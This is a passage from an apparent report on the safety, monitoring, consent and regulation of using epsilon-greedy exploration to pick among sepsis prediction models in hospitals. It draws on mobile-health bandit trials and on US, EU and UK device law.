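The policy used information such as age, weight and recent activity to predict how each option would change a person's steps over the next 24 hours, relative to their usual number. The researchers retrained it every week on data from the whole group and checked each new version on held-out data before using it.

| Extra daily steps in the epsilon-greedy group, compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
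| --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | 296 (P < 0.001) | 210 (P = 0.01) |
| Random messages | 218 (P = 0.005) | 147 (P = 0.10) |
| Fixed rules | 238 (P = 0.002) | 135 (P = 0.10) |

(The paper gives two P values for the first result, and the one shown here fits the reported standard error.)

The researchers specified four main comparisons in advance, all at month 2. None was significant. The comparison of epsilon-greedy with no messages wasn't among them, so the gain of 210 steps is a secondary result. The trial suggests that the policy's messages made people walk slightly more, but it doesn't show that the policy still chose messages better than chance after two months. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward may explain the decline, because it covered only the next 24 hours and didn't reward the policy for keeping people engaged.

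The group without messages also walked about 390 more steps a day in the first month of the trial than before it. Without a control group, as in the glucose pilot by Hotta and colleagues, researchers could mistake a change like that for an effect of the algorithm.

The analysis covers 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled (the paper reports 68%). Some of the others withdrew, some recorded too few days of steps, and some turned out not to meet the entry criteria. The results therefore describe people who kept wearing the device. The paper gives no count of injuries or other adverse events, so it provides little evidence about safety.

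It is also unclear how much the policy explored. Lee and colleagues report setting ε to 0.7 or 0.8. They define ε in the usual way, as the probability of choosing one of the 12 options at random, but they also write that a lower ε leads to more exploration, which contradicts the definition.

If the definition is right, 70% or 80% of the messages were chosen at random, and the option with the best prediction had a 36% or 27% chance of being sent. If ε was instead the probability of following the prediction, 30% or 20% were chosen at random, and that option had a 73% or 82% chance.

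The messages people received don't show which reading is correct. The epsilon-greedy group got 7% more afternoon messages than the random group. If that means 57% against 50%, the afternoon made up 73% of the policy's non-random choices under the first reading (with ε = 0.7) and 60% under the second, and both figures are plausible. Under the first reading, the trial compared a random group with a mostly random one, which would have made any benefit of the predictions harder to detect. Under either reading, PEARL is not a precedent for using ε = 0.1 in a hospital.

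### Oralytics and REINFORCE

Two smaller trials used other algorithms. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease. The app used a form of Thompson sampling to decide, twice a day for 70 days, whether to send each of 79 participants a message encouraging them to brush their teeth well. Sensors in an electric toothbrush measured their brushing.

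The software decided at random whether to send a message, so the trial can estimate the effect of sending one. But because all participants used the same algorithm, the trial can't show whether it did better than a fixed schedule. An engineering fault also made the data from seven participants unusable.

The REINFORCE trial came closer to medical treatment. It randomised 60 people with type 2 diabetes to daily text messages or no messages for six months (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*). Microsoft Personalizer, a commercial contextual bandit, chose features of each message, such as positive or negative framing. The reward was the share of the day's doses the patient took, measured by electronic pill bottles.

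Average adherence was 74.3% with messages and 67.7% without, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between the groups raised the estimate to 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The trial had only 60 patients, so the result depends heavily on that adjustment. It also had no group with ordinary reminders, so the benefit may have come from getting any daily message. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* describes a trial in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression that is better designed for this question, because one group got random messages. Lauffenburger and colleagues don't state how often their algorithm explored.

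In all three trials, an ethics board reviewed the study and participants gave consent. The actions were also mild, since a badly chosen message is usually an annoyance they can ignore. A missing sepsis alert is much more dangerous, and the patient can't know that it is missing. The trials are therefore evidence that bandit software can be used in live studies, but not that exploring among sepsis models is safe. Their most useful lessons for a hospital are about running the software.

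### What to log

A published record of assignment probabilities would have settled the question about PEARL's ε. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) explains that Oralytics saved these probabilities along with the data behind each decision, the random seeds and the code versions. Researchers may be unable to reconstruct some of this later, especially if the code changed during the trial.

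For every decision, the hospital should record:

- the time, the patient, the ward and the value of ε
- which models the patient could get after all exclusions and checks, and the probability of each
- the random number, the chosen model, its version and its alert threshold
- the patient's data as they stood at that moment
- the score and any alert that staff actually saw
- the outcome, and the date on which doctors confirmed it

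The probabilities matter most when ε changes. If ε rises from 0.02 to 0.1 with five candidates, the probability of each alternative rises from 0.004 to 0.02. In importance sampling, a patient given one of these alternatives has a weight of 250 before the change and 50 after it. An analyst who knew only the final ε would give the earlier patients a fifth of their correct weight.

The log also has to record what the algorithm chose separately from what people received. Early in the Oralytics trial, the central software didn't wait long enough for the algorithm's output and sent some participants a blank schedule. The algorithm was working correctly, so a log of its choices alone would have included messages that never arrived. Staff found the fault because their dashboard showed that very few participants had any messages scheduled.

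### Raising ε in stages

The hospital should start with ε = 0 and run the whole system without letting it explore. The software can still make practice draws and log them, while every patient gets the leading model. After that, the hospital can raise ε in steps. For the five original sepsis models, a possible plan is:

| Stage | ε | Patients a month given a model other than the leader | Septic patients among them | Extra missed cases a month |
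| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 27 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 67 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 133 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

Stage 2 is a good test of the software. In most months, between 17 and 37 patients should get a model other than the leader. If somebody enters 0.2 instead of 0.02, the number will be about 267, and the hospital will notice within days. Staff can also report confusing screens while few patients are affected.

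A month without harm in stage 2 is not a good reason to move to stage 3, because the alternatives score very few septic patients at that stage. The hospital should instead require a complete log, the expected number of random draws, working fallbacks and acceptable results for every model in shadow mode.

A hospital should also avoid adding wards and raising ε at the same time. As more people joined Oralytics, the algorithm exceeded the central software's limit on data requests per minute and started to get empty replies. A hospital that changes both at once will take longer to find the cause of a fault like that.

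### How long a bad model can go unnoticed

Suppose all five models have passed the entry standard and exploration has reached ε = 0.1. A fault then reduces one alternative's sensitivity to 0.45, the same as the weakest model in the original example. The faulty model scores about 1.1 patients a day, including a septic patient about once every 18 days. At that rate, it takes about six months to score ten septic patients, and the model scores about 200 patients in that time.

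The hospital decides to remove a model if it catches five or fewer of its first ten septic patients. For a model with sensitivity p, the probability of removal is:

P(removal) = Σ C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), for k from 0 to 5

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten patients the model catches. The probability of removing the model is 74% if p = 0.45, and 1% if p = 0.85, which is as good as the leader. Removing any model that catches six or fewer would raise these probabilities to 90% and 5%.

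By the end of the six months, the faulty model is expected to have missed 5.5 of its ten septic patients, four more than the leader would have missed. It also has a 26% chance of passing the test and staying in the draw. Waiting for another ten cases before testing again would take the hospital another six months.

A lower ε doesn't reduce the harm that occurs before the test. At ε = 0.02, the ten cases take two and a half years to accumulate instead of six months, but the expected number of extra missed cases is still four.

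Shadow mode makes far more difference. If all five models keep running on every patient, the faulty one scores ten septic patients in less than four days, not counting the time doctors need to confirm the diagnoses. Staff never see most of those scores, and the hospital can remove the model before they have seen its scores for many patients. Any hospital that explores among prediction models should therefore also run every candidate in shadow mode.

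The hospital still has to monitor the exploratory decisions separately. Shadow mode can't detect a fault that appears only on the clinician's screen, and treatment that follows an alert can distort the comparison between models.

### Why repeated looks need a different test

The 1% false alarm rate applies to one test on one model. If the hospital repeats the test on each new group of ten septic patients, the four alternatives will go through 40 tests in total over five years. If all four are as good as the leader, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. In shadow mode, each model goes through 100 tests a year, so a good model has a 63% chance of failing at least one over a year.

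A sequential test solves this because its error rate already allows for repeated looks. A simple version compares two explanations of a model's results, that its sensitivity is still 0.85 or that it has fallen to 0.45. The software starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every confirmed septic patient:

- If the model missed the patient, multiply by 0.55/0.15 = 3.67.
- If the model caught the patient, multiply by 0.45/0.85 = 0.53.

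The hospital removes the model when the ratio reaches 100. For example:

| Septic patient | Result | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Missed | 3.7 |
| 2 | Caught | 1.9 |
| 3 | Missed | 7.1 |
| 4 | Missed | 26.1 |
| 5 | Caught | 13.8 |
| 6 | Missed | 50.7 |
| 7 | Missed | 185.8 |

The model has missed five of seven patients, so the hospital removes it without waiting for the tenth.

If the true sensitivity is 0.85, the ratio stays the same on average, because 0.15 × 3.67 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 1. A process like this, which starts at 1 and never goes below 0, has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. The hospital can therefore check after every patient indefinitely, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm for that model stays at or below 1%. With four models, a limit of 400 for each keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 1%.

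With the limit set at 100, a model whose sensitivity is 0.45 from the start reaches it after 11 to 14 septic patients on average. Seeing that many septic patients takes about seven months of exploration or five days of shadow mode.

The test works best for the failure it was designed to find. If sensitivity falls only to 0.70, the ratio tends to go down, and the model will probably stay in use. A second test can compare 0.85 with 0.70, but because this difference is smaller, the test would need 64 to 74 septic patients on average. Collecting them would take more than three years of exploration or about four weeks of shadow mode. The hospital can average the ratios from the two tests and apply the same limit of 100 without losing the 1% guarantee.

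If the hospital accepted a model at 0.80 or 0.78, the comparison has to start from a value below 0.85. Otherwise the test may eventually lead to the model's removal even though it performs as well as expected.

A long period of good results can also delay the detection of a later decline. After 100 patients at 0.85, the ratio will usually be extremely small, and it could take many missed cases to bring it back up. The usual remedy, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. CUSUM reacts much faster to a model that gets worse after years of good performance.

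Because the test resets, a false alarm will happen eventually, but with a limit of 100, the average wait is at least 100 septic patients. Exploration takes five years to reach that many patients but shadow mode takes only five weeks, so the shadow test needs a higher limit. At 10,000, false alarms for each model are at least ten years apart on average, and the test still detects a fall to 0.45 within about 25 septic patients on average, or nine days.

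These guarantees assume that patients' results are independent and that the hospital eventually identifies every septic patient. Without the chart reviews described earlier, the ratio could stay low while the model harms patients.

### Stopping limits

Monitoring can reveal some faults before anyone knows their cause. Both Oralytics and MiWaves, a trial of an app to help young adults reduce their cannabis use, checked whether the algorithm was sending too many or too few messages. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that neither trial found an unreasonable number. The check was automatic in MiWaves, while staff did it by hand in Oralytics.

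A hospital can count alerts in the same way. A model with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-alert rate of 10% raises an alert for about 14% of patients. If a software fault stopped all alerts, a limit of 50 consecutive patients without an alert would catch the fault after about six and a half weeks of exploration, with a 3% chance of a false alarm in a year. In shadow mode, the hospital could set the limit at 80 consecutive patients. The faulty software would reach that limit in a day and a half, and a working model would reach it by chance about once in 50 years.

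Each important patient group needs its own limits, but exploration provides far too little data for them. For example, 80 septic patients a year take drugs that suppress the immune system, and exploration gives each alternative only 1.6 of them, so ten cases would take more than six years. In shadow mode, ten cases take about six and a half weeks. If a group is too small even for shadow mode, the hospital should leave it out of the draw.

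The protocol should state every limit and the response to it before the first exploratory decision. For the sepsis models, it could include:

| Signal | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A model reaches the limit of its sequential test, overall or in one patient group | Remove the model from the draw, for all patients or for that group |
| A model raises no alerts for 50 patients in a row, or 80 in shadow mode | Remove the model and look for a software fault |
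| The number of random draws is far from what ε predicts | Set ε to 0 |
| A patient comes to serious harm after an exploratory decision | Set ε to 0 until the safety board has reviewed the case |
| Exploration reaches its end date or its maximum number of extra missed cases | Set ε to 0 permanently |

The fourth rule will sometimes stop exploration over a harm that the leading model would also have failed to prevent. The hospital loses some time when this happens, but a statistical limit might not stop exploration until several more patients had been injured. The last rule sets an end to exploration, which would otherwise continue indefinitely with a fixed ε.

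### The safety board

Clinical trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, an independent committee that reviews patient safety and data quality during the trial. Trella and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm also needs real-time monitoring. A board that meets every three months can't respond quickly when the algorithm fails.

Software or staff on duty should be able to stop exploration immediately, but only the board should be able to restart it. This prevents the team that built the policy from dismissing an alarm as false because it wants to finish the study. The board should also approve each increase in ε.

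For the sepsis models, the board needs at least a doctor who treats sepsis, a ward nurse, a statistician who understands adaptive assignment, and a patient representative. None of them should have developed a candidate model or stand to gain from its success. They need results for each model and patient group.

Some problems need a formal trial rather than another adjustment to the policy. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, distinguish between monitoring a model's technical performance, monitoring whether patients still seem to benefit, and producing evidence that the model causes the benefit. They propose a protocol for deciding when a warning from either kind of monitoring should lead to a formal trial. For example, the sepsis alerts might remain accurate while patients no longer get antibiotics earlier. Trying more models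 at random wouldn't explain why, so the board should ask for a trial of the alert itself.

### Returning to the baseline

A fallback is a procedure that takes over automatically when the main system fails. Oralytics stored a schedule for the rest of the 70 days on each participant's phone. The algorithm crashed twice, and each time the app followed the most recent schedule. If the software couldn't create a schedule, it sent each message with a probability of 0.5. Oralytics also kept damaged data out of the algorithm's updates.

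The sepsis system should give every patient the baseline model with probability 1 whenever a score is late, a required measurement is missing or outside its possible range, the assignment probabilities don't add up to 1, or the log can't save a decision. A random fallback is reasonable for messages about brushing teeth, but in a hospital it would make exploration more frequent when the software was least reliable. The log should label assignments to the baseline made under this rule, so that analysts don't mistake them for ordinary choices of the baseline.

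The baseline model should run on a separate computer. In MiWaves, the cloud computer twice ran so low on memory that the central software malfunctioned and the algorithm and database crashed. A baseline model on the same machine could have failed with them. Even on a separate computer, the baseline may depend on the same laboratory data as the other models, so the hospital also needs a fallback that uses no model, such as having nurses check every patient for sepsis at set times until the system is working again.

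Staff have to know when the model has stopped running, because a patient it is no longer scoring looks the same on the screen as one it has found to be at low risk. The screen should therefore show the time of the last successful score and a clear warning if the next one is late.

Another fault in MiWaves would be more dangerous in a hospital. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but nobody updated the algorithm's list to match, so one person got the option meant for another. If the same thing happened with sepsis scores, a healthy patient could get antibiotics while a septic one got no alert. The software should check the patient's identity again just before it displays a score, and show only an error message if the records don't match.

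The hospital can test all of this while ε is still 0 by disconnecting the laboratory data, filling the computer's memory, delaying a model's reply and moving a fictitious patient to another bed. Exploration shouldn't start unless the baseline or the manual checks take over each time.

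## Consent, ethical review and regulatory approval

Once the fallbacks work, the hospital needs permission to raise ε above 0. Who must give it depends partly on whether choosing actions at random in order to learn counts as research on human subjects.

### Research or quality improvement

In the United States, the Common Rule (45 CFR 46) governs research that the federal government funds or conducts. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention, interaction or identifiable private records. The patients in the random draw fit this description, and so do the doctors and nurses if the hospital studies how they respond to each model. It is less clear whether exploration counts as research.

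A hospital could argue that using epsilon-greedy exploration to compare sepsis models is quality improvement. The hospital wants to know which model works best on its own patients, with its own laboratory and staff, and the answer may not hold elsewhere. It will use the answer immediately to improve care. Hospitals also routinely replace one alert with another without asking an ethics board.

The Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of US research ethics, separates research from practice by purpose. As Berry quotes it, practice provides diagnosis or treatment "to particular individuals", while research tests a hypothesis and contributes to general knowledge. Epsilon-greedy does both, because it uses the leading model to help the current patient and the random draw to learn. The Belmont Report recommends ethical review for any activity with an element of research, so epsilon-greedy needs review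 even when ε is small.

The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) treats a quality project as research if it introduces an untested clinical intervention partly to establish how well it works. An intention to publish doesn't determine whether a project is research. In *Determining When Quality Improvement Initiatives Should Be Considered Research*, Casarett, Karlawish and Sugarman (2000) proposed asking instead whether most of the patients involved can expect to benefit from what the project finds. At the invented hospital, most of the 1,600 patients a year who get a model other than the leader can't expect to benefit, because they will have gone home before the results change anything.

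The line between research and clinical care is also unclear in the UK. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research there, called for greater clarity about when AI-related activities count as research (HRA, 2026). Its chief executive, Matt Westmore, described the boundaries between research, innovation and clinical care as increasingly blurred.

Classifying exploration as research creates a practical difficulty, because an ethics board normally approves a protocol with a planned number of people in each group. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, warn that some common safeguards don't work well for systems that experiment autonomously. An epsilon-greedy policy can change which model it favours after the board has met, so the board can't know how many patients each model will score. The board can instead approve limits, such as a maximum ε, a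 fixed list of candidate models and a maximum number of extra missed cases.

### When uncertainty runs out

Researchers usually justify random assignment by equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which option is better. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that a trial is acceptable if informed experts disagree about which option is better, even when the doctor treating the patient has a slight preference.

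A fixed ε that meets this requirement on the first day can violate it a few months later. The table shows what the invented hospital might know after a year of exploration. The last column assumes that every sensitivity from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start and that the leader's sensitivity is 0.85.

| Model | Septic patients caught, out of 20 | Chance that it is at least as good as the leader |
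| --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 16 | 20% |
| Third | 16 | 20% |
| Fourth | 14 | 3% |
| Weakest | 9 | 0.001% |

Experts could still disagree about the second and third models, but nobody could reasonably be uncertain about the weakest. A fixed ε still assigns it as many patients as the second or the third. If the weakest model catches two of its first five septic patients, who take about three months to accrue, its chance is already down to about 0.6%.

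Berry recalls thinking, when he first learned about fixed randomisation, that equipoise might justify it for the first few patients but that it seemed unethical to continue once some treatments were doing badly. Trialists avoided the dilemma by staying blind to the results, which he also considers unethical. A hospital that runs epsilon-greedy couldn't use that defence, because its software ranks the models after every result. Berry proposes letting an option's assignment probability fall to 0. The hospital could, for example, remove a model once its chance of matching the leader drops below 5%, correcting for repeated looks at the data.

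Shadow mode makes equipoise harder to claim. After the models have scored every patient for a year, few experts would be uncertain about which of the best two detects more sepsis. They may still be uncertain whether one model's alerts lead to better care, for instance because they arrive earlier or staff trust them more. A hospital with good shadow data therefore has to base its case for a random draw on that uncertainty.

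### Consent, notice or a waiver

The main objection to exploring without consent is that it uses patients as a means to help others. If the draw assigns a septic woman to the weakest model, she has a 55% chance of getting no alert, compared with 15% under the leading model. Later patients benefit from what the hospital learns, but nobody has asked her whether she wants to take that risk.

Supporters of exploration reply that untested routine care is also a badly designed experiment. The widely used Epic Sepsis Model, for example, missed two-thirds of septic patients in independent validation. A hospital that installs such a model exposes everyone to it and may never find out how it performs. Supporters therefore see little sense in requiring consent for an 8% chance of getting another model but not for a 100% chance of getting an unproven one. This is a persuasive argument for testing models,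 but it doesn't justify assigning them at random if shadow mode can supply the same information. It is weakest for a patient who gets a model that the hospital believes to be worse.

Writers on the learning health system, in which hospitals collect evidence as part of ordinary care, take a third position. In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) argue that hospitals have a duty to keep learning and that patients have some duty to contribute. Their framework also includes duties to give each patient the best clinical care and to avoid extra burdens. Some of the same researchers later argued that simply notifying patients may be enough when a comparison carries very little risk. A comparison of two wordings of an alert could qualify, but an unrestricted draw among the five sepsis models could not, because it conflicts with the duty to give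 each patient the best care.

US law allows an ethics board to waive consent under several conditions. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people encounter in daily life or routine examinations. It must be impracticable to do the research without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm patients' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform patients afterwards.

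A review board should consider both the average risk and the risk to the patients most exposed. At the invented hospital, exploration adds 13.4 missed cases to 20,000 encounters, or about one in 1,500, which the hospital could present as minimal risk. But for a septic patient assigned to the weakest model, the chance of being missed rises by 40 percentage points. If the hospital keeps the baseline alert on for everyone, the main added risk is a false alert, and a waiver of consent is much easier to justify. The board should therefore decide on consent and safeguards together.

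Practicability is a separate obstacle to waiving consent. Asking each of the about 55 patients the hospital admits a day would take time, but that inconvenience does not make it impracticable. A better reason is that confusion, a common sign of sepsis, may leave a patient unable to consent.

The hospital also can't assume that the risk is minimal just because every candidate treatment is in accepted use. In the SUPPORT trial, US researchers assigned 1,316 extremely premature infants to the lower or upper part of the oxygen range that was then standard. In the lower group, 19.9% died before discharge, compared with 16.2% in the upper group, but severe eye disease was about twice as common among survivors in the upper group. The US Office for Human Research Protections concluded in 2013 that the consent forms had not described these risks adequately. Many ethicists disagreed, because both oxygen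 levels were accepted care. The trial still shows that choosing at random between two accepted options can change which harms a person faces.

If a board accepts notice instead of consent, the notice should state that a computer sometimes chooses the sepsis model at random, and explain how to opt out. The software can use the leading model for anyone who opts out. If 5% of patients opt out, the hospital loses only about 5% of its exploratory data.

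### Who bears the burden

Under the schedule ε = min(1, 100/t), each of the first 100 patients has an 80% chance of getting a model other than the leader. By the end of the year, the chance is 0.4%. People admitted in the first two days therefore face the highest individual risk from exploration, simply because of when they fell ill. Starting with data from shadow mode would remove the reason for this random phase.

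Patients in a small group can take the same risk as everyone else during exploration but benefit less from the model it selects. Suppose model A detects 80% of sepsis cases in all groups. Model B detects only 60% of cases among the 80 septic patients a year who take drugs that suppress the immune system, but 85% among the rest. B becomes the leader because it detects 83% of cases overall, but it misses 32 of those 80 patients a year, when A would have missed 16.

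Berry also argues that the case for a randomised trial depends on how many people stand to benefit. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, so the benefits of a large randomised trial can far exceed its cost. Tay–Sachs disease affects fewer than 50 newborns a year, and he considers randomising them unethical as well as impractical. A very small patient group in the hospital is closer to the Tay–Sachs case, since few later patients will benefit from what earlier ones went through.

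Members of the UK public have supported a stricter test than whether AI improves the average result. In *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), describes workshops in which 78 members of the public helped develop principles for regulating medical AI. One principle was that AI should not lead to worse care for any group. An epsilon-greedy policy that favours the same option for all patients can violate this principle even while its average reward improves.

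The burden on patients also depends on the site, because staff at understaffed hospitals probably catch fewer of the cases that a model misses. If a company chose such hospitals because approval was easiest to get there, it would be exploring where exploration does the most harm, and better-staffed hospitals could then use the results. Limiting exploration to well-staffed sites is safer, though the findings may not apply elsewhere. A reasonable compromise is to explore at well-staffed sites first, then run the chosen model in shadow mode at the others before it goes live there.

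### The United States

A study approved by an ethics board may still be subject to medical device law. US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the hospital first has to establish whether each candidate, and the software that chooses among them, is a device.

The investigational-device rules (21 CFR 812) cover research on people to determine whether a device is safe or effective. That definition doesn't mention generalisable knowledge, so the argument about quality improvement is weaker here. A study that could pose a serious risk to patients needs approval from both the ethics board and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A study in which a random draw can remove a sepsis alert might well pose such a risk. A lower-risk study needs only the board's approval and has a shorter list of duties.

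A study of devices that FDA has already cleared can be exempt from the agency's rules on investigational devices if the hospital uses each device as its labelling describes. FDA's separate rules on consent and ethical review still apply. Since 2024, those rules have allowed review boards to waive consent for minimal-risk studies, on conditions like those in the Common Rule.

Manufacturers might hope to use a predetermined change control plan. Once FDA has authorised the plan, they can make changes to a device within the plan's limits without a new submission each time. Afdideh and colleagues describe FDA's guidance of August 2025, under which a plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. AEGIS is one way to turn such a plan into release rules. The guidance isn't binding, but the statute that allows these plans is,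 and a manufacturer has to keep to the plan that FDA authorised.

A plan of this kind doesn't fit random switching well. It permits a new version after it has passed tests set in advance, whereas exploration puts a version into use to find out how good it is. A plan also belongs to the manufacturer of a particular device, so if the five sepsis models come from five companies, none of their plans covers a hospital's software for switching among them.

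In the most plausible case, a single manufacturer submits all the versions and the switching rule as one device. The manufacturer would have to show that every version is acceptable alone and that switching between them is safe. The plan could then cover later changes, such as removing a version or adding one that has passed the same tests. If the hospital also used the draws to study which version is safer, it would still need to address consent and the investigational-device rules, because permission to switch versions would not cover experiments.

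Ordinary incident reports are unlikely to reveal the harm from exploration. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse events in the FDA's database, across 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The reviewers judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing safety, partly because it doesn't count a gradual decline in performance as an adverse event. It would also miss the small fall in overall sensitivity that exploration causes.

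### The European Union

The EU Medical Device Regulation defines a clinical investigation as a systematic investigation on people to assess a device's safety or performance. An exploratory draw that tests which sepsis model works best appears to meet this definition, whether or not the hospital wants generalisable knowledge. An investigation meant to gain approval for a model needs ethical review, authorisation and informed consent. The Regulation makes a narrow exception to the consent requirement for emergencies in which nobody can obtain consent in time, but unlike American rules, it has no general waiver for minimal risk.

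Lighter requirements can apply if all the models already carry the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU rules, and the hospital uses each for its intended purpose. Some of these requirements vary by member state, so the hospital needs its national authority to confirm in writing which ones apply.

The AI Act adds rules for high-risk AI, which includes many medical devices. Two of its provisions are particularly relevant:

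- Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after their release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Sepsis alerts can create such a loop, because they change treatment and therefore the outcomes from which the system learns.
- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules, after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the initial assessment.

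Under Article 43(4), a provider could try to document the list of candidates, the formula, the highest permitted ε and the rules for removing a model. It would also have to state how performance may change, which would let an assessor see how much a patient's chance of being missed depends on which model is randomly selected. A sixth model added a year later would need its own justification. Afdideh and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a substantial modification, so a provider shouldn't assume that the exception covers random switching.

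The EU's requirements for high-risk AI don't apply to medical devices yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review (July 2026), gives the delayed dates as 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The device rules remain in force during the delay. In *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), Morgan Lewis points out that manufacturers will still have to comply with both regimes, and expects AI requirements to move into the device rules or related guidance.

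### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the binding law is still the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. A manufacturer that wants to test an unapproved device on patients must notify MHRA in advance, and research in the National Health Service (NHS) also needs ethical review and HRA approval.

Ethical review and regulatory approval are separate. BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process*, a research contractor's press release, describes a study of Forest 1, a device that measures brain activity with ultrasound. The study falls outside the rules for device investigations because it uses the device as a research tool, but it still went through ethical review and HRA approval. A hospital might likewise find that its exploration needs one but not the other.

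The UK's draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 are proposed for adoption in December 2026 and would come into force in June 2027, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that a software manufacturer could list the changes it expects to make in a predetermined change control plan, much as in the United States. But MHRA notes that the draft provisions exclude Class I, the lowest risk class. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, many AI products are in Class I because their manufacturers classified them that way themselves.

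The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes how such plans might work, though its findings are not formal guidance. The programme tested regulatory questions on seven AI products between April 2025 and March 2026. One was an NHS tool that summarises patient records at discharge. Its plan covered changes to prompts, reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring settings. Each change had defined triggers and evidence requirements, needed human sign-off, and could not proceed if the tool missed a threshold.

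Epsilon-greedy changes which model is used for a patient without anyone approving the change. An approval plan could require sign-off for each candidate model and each increase in ε, but not for each random draw. Each candidate would have to meet the plan's thresholds separately.

The Airlock also found that the type of technical change doesn't determine how significant the change is. Removing a clinician's confirmation from DeepX, a dermatology product, could alter the risk without any change to the model. Similarly, all five sepsis models might stay as they were when approved, but random switching changes which one a patient gets and how well staff know it. MHRA adds that users tend to check outputs less carefully as they get used to an accurate system, so an approval shouldn't treat human oversight as a fixed safeguard.

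The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent advisory body set up by the MHRA, published 44 recommendations on 10 September. The most relevant is staged authorisation, which the MHRA summary compares to L-plates for learner drivers. New models would enter use under close supervision and tight limits, and would need evidence of safety in practice before getting fuller authorisation. HTN reports that these early deployments could take place with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes another recommendation for change plans that cover adaptive devices and limit the scope of planned changes.

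Staged authorisation resembles a plan to raise ε in steps, and it may eventually provide the best legal route for exploration. But the recommendation is meant for supervising a new model, and it doesn't imply that a hospital may keep assigning patients at random after learning which model is worse. The Commission also heard that patients want to know when AI is part of their care, but telling them this doesn't tell them that the model was chosen at random.

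The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) explains that this didn't change the law. Gazeta News' *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026) reports that the government intends to publish a draft implementation plan by the end of the year and the full plan by spring 2027.

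| Text | Force in late 2026 | Does it permit random switching? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Common Rule and FDA's rules on consent and device investigations | Binding where they apply | Only as an approved or exempt study |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Guidance | Possibly, for validated versions within one authorised device |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Only under the rules for investigations or approved devices |
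| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 43 | Law, but duties for devices start in August 2028 | Unclear, even if the provider documents it in advance |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding | No specific provision for it |
| Draft UK amendment of 2026 | Draft | Unclear, and not for Class I devices |
| AI Airlock report | Findings | No |
| National Commission's recommendations | Accepted, not yet law | No |

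### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should have these documents before the first exploratory decision:

- **A decision on research status.** The ethics board states in writing whether exploration is research and why. The team that built the policy doesn't make this decision.
- **The case for a random draw.** It names the question that exploration would answer, and explains why neither shadow mode nor a fixed randomised trial would be enough.
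- **A statement of uncertainty for each candidate.** This gives its shadow-mode results, the evidence that experts could still disagree about it, and the result that would remove it from the draw.
- **The consent form, notice or waiver request.** A waiver request gives the risk for the worst-placed patient as well as the average. A notice explains how to opt out and which model the patient will then get.
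- **An estimate of who is exposed.** It covers each patient group and site, the first weeks separately, and the expected number of extra missed cases in each.
- **The regulatory file.** For every candidate and for the switching software, it gives the manufacturer, version, approved purpose and device class, with any letters from the regulator. If the hospital relies on an exemption, the file cites the exact provision.
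- **The authorised change plan, if there is one.** The manufacturer marks the passages that cover switching among models, and the reviewer checks that they cover random switching in particular.
- **The full protocol.** It specifies the formula, the maximum ε, the exclusions, the stopping limits, the fallback, and the safety board's members and powers.
- **The contracts.** Each manufacturer agrees in writing to the random use of its model. The contracts also state who monitors it, who reports harm, and who compensates a patient whom an exploratory decision has injured.
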